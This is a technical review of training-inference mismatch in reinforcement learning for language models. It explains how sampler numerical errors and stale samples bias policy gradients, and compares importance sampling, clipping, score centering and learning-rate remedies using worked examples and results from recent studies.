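Suppose the next token has two options. The training software gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5), but the sampler's probabilities are (0.6, 0.4). Every response has an advantage of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The derivative of $\log\pi_\theta$ with respect to the first token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is 0.5 if the sample is the first token and −0.5 if it is the second. The expected update is

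$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times(-0.5)=0.1.$$

The expected value of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is zero when the samples $y$ come from $\pi_\theta$, but generally not when they come from a different policy. The proof that a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged relies on this value being zero. Without importance weighting, adding a constant to every reward therefore generally changes the expected update when the samples come from a different policy.

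To see where, write $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. Marek and Ryabinin split the expected update after a given beginning of a response into

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]+\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,s).$$

The covariance term depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, called drift, depends only on the average reward, and when that average is positive, drift trains the policy to imitate the sampler.

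Imitating a fixed sampler would do limited damage, since the policy in the example would move to (0.6, 0.4) and stop. But developers regularly copy the new weights to the inference engine, and its numerical errors remain. Suppose those errors always add 0.405 to the first token's log-odds, enough to raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.6. When the policy reaches 0.6, the updated sampler is at 0.69, and when the policy reaches that, the sampler is at 0.77. After ten rounds the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.98, even though every response earned the same reward.

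Real errors are less consistent, but Marek and Ryabinin saw the predicted pattern when they added a small fixed error to the sampler's weights. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, whose average is positive, and most stable when they subtracted each group's mean reward. Subtracting the mean reduces drift but can't remove it, because the average is zero only over whole responses. Partway through a response, the expected advantage is positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake.

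### One ratio per response or one per token

Importance sampling removes the bias by weighting each sample by its importance ratio. In the two-token example, the ratios are $0.5/0.6\approx0.833$ and $0.5/0.4=1.25$, and the weighted average of the gradients is zero again. For a whole response, the exact weight is the product of all its token ratios.

The product varies enormously for long responses. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size. For $n$ samples with weights $W_1,\dots,W_n$, it is

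$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

Eight samples with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one weight is 8 and the other seven are 1, the effective sample size is 3.2, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average of three samples. If the log-ratios of individual tokens are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effective sample size is about 67 percent of the batch for responses of 1,000 tokens and 1.8 percent for responses of 10,000.

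Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, observed this while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with samples up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the policy moved sharply away from the sampler and the reward collapsed, even though they had capped each response's weight at 8. Their method scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size, so the rate drops when the sample size does, and uses a baseline chosen to minimize variance. On a tool-use task with a lag of two updates, it matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

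Most developers use token ratios separately, without multiplying them. Zheng and colleagues show when this is justified. Write each ratio as $w_t=1+\delta_t$. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t=1-T+\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t,$$

where the approximation drops all products of two or more $\delta$'s. With this sum as the weight on the reward, and the sampled responses held fixed, the gradient is

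$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

This is the token-level policy gradient. It equals the exact gradient when every ratio is 1, and is close to it when the numerical discrepancy and the staleness, accumulated over the whole response, are both small. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the token-level method gives each token's gradient a weight of 1.001, while the exact weight is about 2.72. The token-level method corrects for how likely the policy is to choose each token, but does not correct for how likely it was to reach that point in the text.

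Zheng and colleagues tested the analysis on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, generating responses in 8-bit arithmetic and training in 16-bit. With one update per batch, token-level ratios kept training stable and produced the best scores, while removing them made training collapse quickly. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores. The theory predicts both results, since neither variant approximates the gradient of the expected reward.

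### Clipping, truncation and masking

Even a single token's ratio can be too variable to use. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues estimate that their bound on the gradient's error is more than twenty times larger with exact token-level correction than with no correction. Most of the increase comes from a few tokens to which the two programs assign very different probabilities. Developers therefore limit the ratios, which brings back some bias.

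Truncation replaces a ratio above a cap with the cap, while masking drops the token or the whole response. The table shows the expected update to the first token's logit in the two-token example. The cap is 1.1, below the usual 2 to 5, so that its effect is visible with only two tokens.

| Correction | Advantage of 1 for both tokens | Reward of 1 for the first token, 0 for the second |
|---|---|---|
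| Correct update | 0 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Exact ratio | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ratio truncated at 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Tokens with a ratio above 1.1 masked | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score centering | 0 | 0.24 |

Truncation removes only part of the drift. Masking can cause more drift than no correction, because dropping the second token leaves only updates that favour the first.

A fixed cap also treats tokens unequally. If the training software's odds for a token are a third of the inference engine's, the discrepancy factor is below 1 and the cap has no effect. If they are three times as high, the factor is 2.5 for a token to which the inference engine gave a probability of 0.1, but only 1.07 for one to which it gave 0.9. A cap of 2 therefore reduces only the first factor. Yu and colleagues lower the cap as the model's confidence rises, so that it takes effect at the same disagreement in odds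 at nearly every confidence level. Their method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

PPO uses clipping to stop updates that have already gone far enough. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage contributes none once its ratio drops below 0.8. If the ratio's denominator is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, clipping limits staleness but does not correct the numerical discrepancy. If the denominator is the policy just before the current batch of updates, clipping corrects neither the numerical discrepancy nor any staleness that built up earlier.

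When DeepSeek trained V3.2, it masked a whole response if the response had a negative advantage and the average of $\log(\mu/\pi_\theta)$ over its tokens exceeded a threshold. DeepSeek's reasoning was that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but can be misled by mistakes that the current policy has become unlikely to make. Because $\mu$ is the probability that the inference engine recorded, the test covers both sources of mismatch. It never masks responses with positive advantages, however far they are from the current policy.

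### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove drift without using ratios. For each response prefix, they replace $s$ with $s-\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]$, so a constant reward has no effect on average. In the example, they would subtract 0.1 from both gradients.

The average $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]$ is a sum over the vocabulary that can be computed at each token position. Storing the sampler's full distribution would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. In the reported tests, storing probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position, and approximating the rest with the training software's probabilities, worked as well as the full calculation and added at most 1 percent to training time.

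In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems while the sampler ran at reduced numerical precision. With 8-bit numbers, training was stable even without a correction. When the sampler stored its record of earlier text in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent training accuracy and truncated importance sampling reached 51 percent. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30 percent, truncated importance sampling 12 percent, and every other method less than 5 percent. The mismatch was made severe on purpose, as a stand-in for longer training with milder errors.

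Score centering still measures the covariance under the sampler. In the two-token example, if only the first token earns a reward, the correct update is the product of the policy's two probabilities, but the centered update is the product of the sampler's two probabilities, which is 0.24. If the policy has learned to choose the first token 95 percent of the time and the sampler has not been refreshed, the correct update is 0.0475, and the centered update is about five times too large. This hardly matters when the sampler and the policy differ only by numerical errors, which stay small.

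### Staleness feeds on itself

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two sources. They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each run had 40 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, and they repeated each configuration three times. One sampler used 8-bit arithmetic with current weights, while the other used accurate arithmetic but kept the initial weights throughout. The table shows test accuracy for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2 percent and reached 46.5 percent with on-policy training.

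| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both of the last two | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centering matched on-policy accuracy with the 8-bit sampler but did much worse with the stale one, where adding importance weights helped. PPO failed with the stale sampler in these experiments because the denominator of its probability ratio was the policy before each batch. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO collapsed with a low-precision sampler but not with a stale one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of experiments to the choice of denominator.

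During training, the logarithm of the numerical-discrepancy factor in $w_t$ stayed near 0.02 per token, while the logarithm of the staleness factor grew by two orders of magnitude. Numerical errors therefore bias each step by roughly the same amount, but staleness comes from the updates themselves, so the updates it biases can increase it further.

Training makes a token with a negative advantage less likely, but the stale sampler keeps producing it at the old rate, so training keeps lowering its probability. If that probability has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, importance weighting multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient by 0.1. Score centering has no such ratio, so it does not shrink the contribution.

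Let $\Delta$ be the total change in the weights since the last refresh, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ the correct gradient. While $\Delta$ is small, the bias that remains after a correction is roughly proportional to it and equals $-M\Delta$ for some matrix $M$. The next update then turns $\Delta$ into approximately

$$\Delta-\eta M\Delta+\eta g.$$

Where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, the accumulated change compounds until the next refresh. Li and colleagues measured the bias directly and found that under score centering it grew in proportion to the size of $\Delta$, reaching 2.5 times the gradient noise by step 40. Under importance sampling, it stayed within the noise.

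Importance sampling breaks the loop only while its ratios don't vary too much. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size, computed here from individual token ratios, fell below half the batch at step 11. At the same step, importance sampling began to diverge from on-policy training, and it ended with an accuracy of 0.5 percent, compared with 33.4 percent before training. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed, the effective sample size would have fallen below half the batch three steps later, so a few extreme ratios made the failure happen earlier.

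Li and colleagues propose the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), which corrects each source of discrepancy separately. It removes numerical drift by centering, clips the staleness ratio with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the denominator, and copies the current weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size drops below one half. On the larger model, DLC reached 51.9 percent, close to the 57.6 percent of on-policy training, and refreshed the sampler only once in each 40-step run. Importance sampling with the same refresh rule averaged 36.6 percent because one of its three runs collapsed. On the smaller model, DLC reached 31.7 percent under staleness, no better than importance sampling with centering. Li and colleagues did not test that combination, the strongest alternative to DLC, on the larger model.

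When the sampler was not refreshed, two of the three DLC runs on the larger model fell below their starting accuracy. The policy had begun to write tokens that the stale sampler gave probabilities below 0.001, and reweighting the sampler's responses cannot correct text that almost never appears in them. The collapse was visible in samples from the current policy but not in the KL divergence measured on the sampler's text.

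### How old samples can be

Whether a lag of ten updates makes training collapse depends on the size of the updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They used ordinary GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. On two small Llama models, training was stable when $S\eta$ was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when $S\eta$ was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval between refreshes therefore required halving the learning rate.

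Among the runs that failed, the number of updates before collapse depended only on the learning rate, not on the refresh interval. It was 32 at $\eta=10^{-6}$ and 320 at $\eta=10^{-7}$. Collapse times are known only to the nearest refresh, so the agreement may be less exact than it looks. With 32 updates between refreshes, a tenfold reduction in the learning rate only delayed the failure, so a run that improves for longer at a lower rate may still be unstable. A further cut to $8\times10^{-8}$ kept training stable for about 1,400 updates.

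### Better arithmetic or smaller steps

Training and generating in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer resolution than the usual BF16, reduces the numerical mismatch between the training and generation programs. Batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, remove another source of mismatch but are usually slower.

For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which experts processed each token and uses the same experts in training. DeepSeek found this crucial and has used it since the March 2025 version of V3. Routing replay also changes the policy that training optimizes, because the updated model would sometimes choose other experts. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit with one update per batch. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless they used both replay and clipping. Replaying the training software's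 own earlier choices worked better with two updates, and replaying the inference engine's choices worked better with four or eight.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (February 2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is an optimization problem. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the mismatch jumped and accuracy collapsed at about step 300. Using FP16 did not prevent the collapse, and token-level truncation was the only importance-sampling correction they tried that did. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small. They reason that a difference due only to rounding should not depend on the size of the updates.

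Their remedy is to halve the learning rate repeatedly until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They base the timing on an early surge in response length, because their bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length. In the 4-billion-parameter run, responses became about three times longer around step 110, which raises the bound about ninefold. Halving the rate every 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, but this number comes from only two models.

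Zhong and colleagues' May 2026 study separates the two explanations better because it removes the numerical mismatch altogether. Their inference engine, VeXact, runs the training software's model code with batch-invariant kernels, so the engine and the training software give identical probabilities. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, changing only the engine between runs and making one update per batch so that samples were never stale. With vLLM, performance began to fall after step 280, and the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition dropped from 29.3 to 6.7 percent. With VeXact, training remained stable and the score reached 53.4 percent.

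This is strong evidence that numerical mismatch caused the collapse. FP16's failure in the other study is consistent with this, because FP16 reduces the differences without removing them. The learning-rate experiments help explain how such small errors can do so much damage, because their effects build up faster when updates are larger. I think the two accounts are compatible, but calling the mismatch an optimization problem understates the role of arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether a lower learning rate would have saved the vLLM runs, and Zhang and colleagues had no run with zero mismatch.

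Comparisons with VeXact, the zero-mismatch engine, also show which corrections work. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 when the PPO ratio used the inference engine's probabilities as the denominator, and eventually to near zero when the ratio used the training software's. In the second case, estimates of the KL divergence looked normal for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, because both probabilities in the ratio came from the training software. Truncating token ratios and also rejecting responses with a large total discrepancy gave results close to the VeXact run.

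Even exact arithmetic does not prevent samples from becoming stale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which generation and training share one engine and one set of weights. The system computes logits in 32-bit precision and replays expert choices, so only small numerical differences remain. But it keeps generating responses while the model changes, so some are out of date by the time training uses them.
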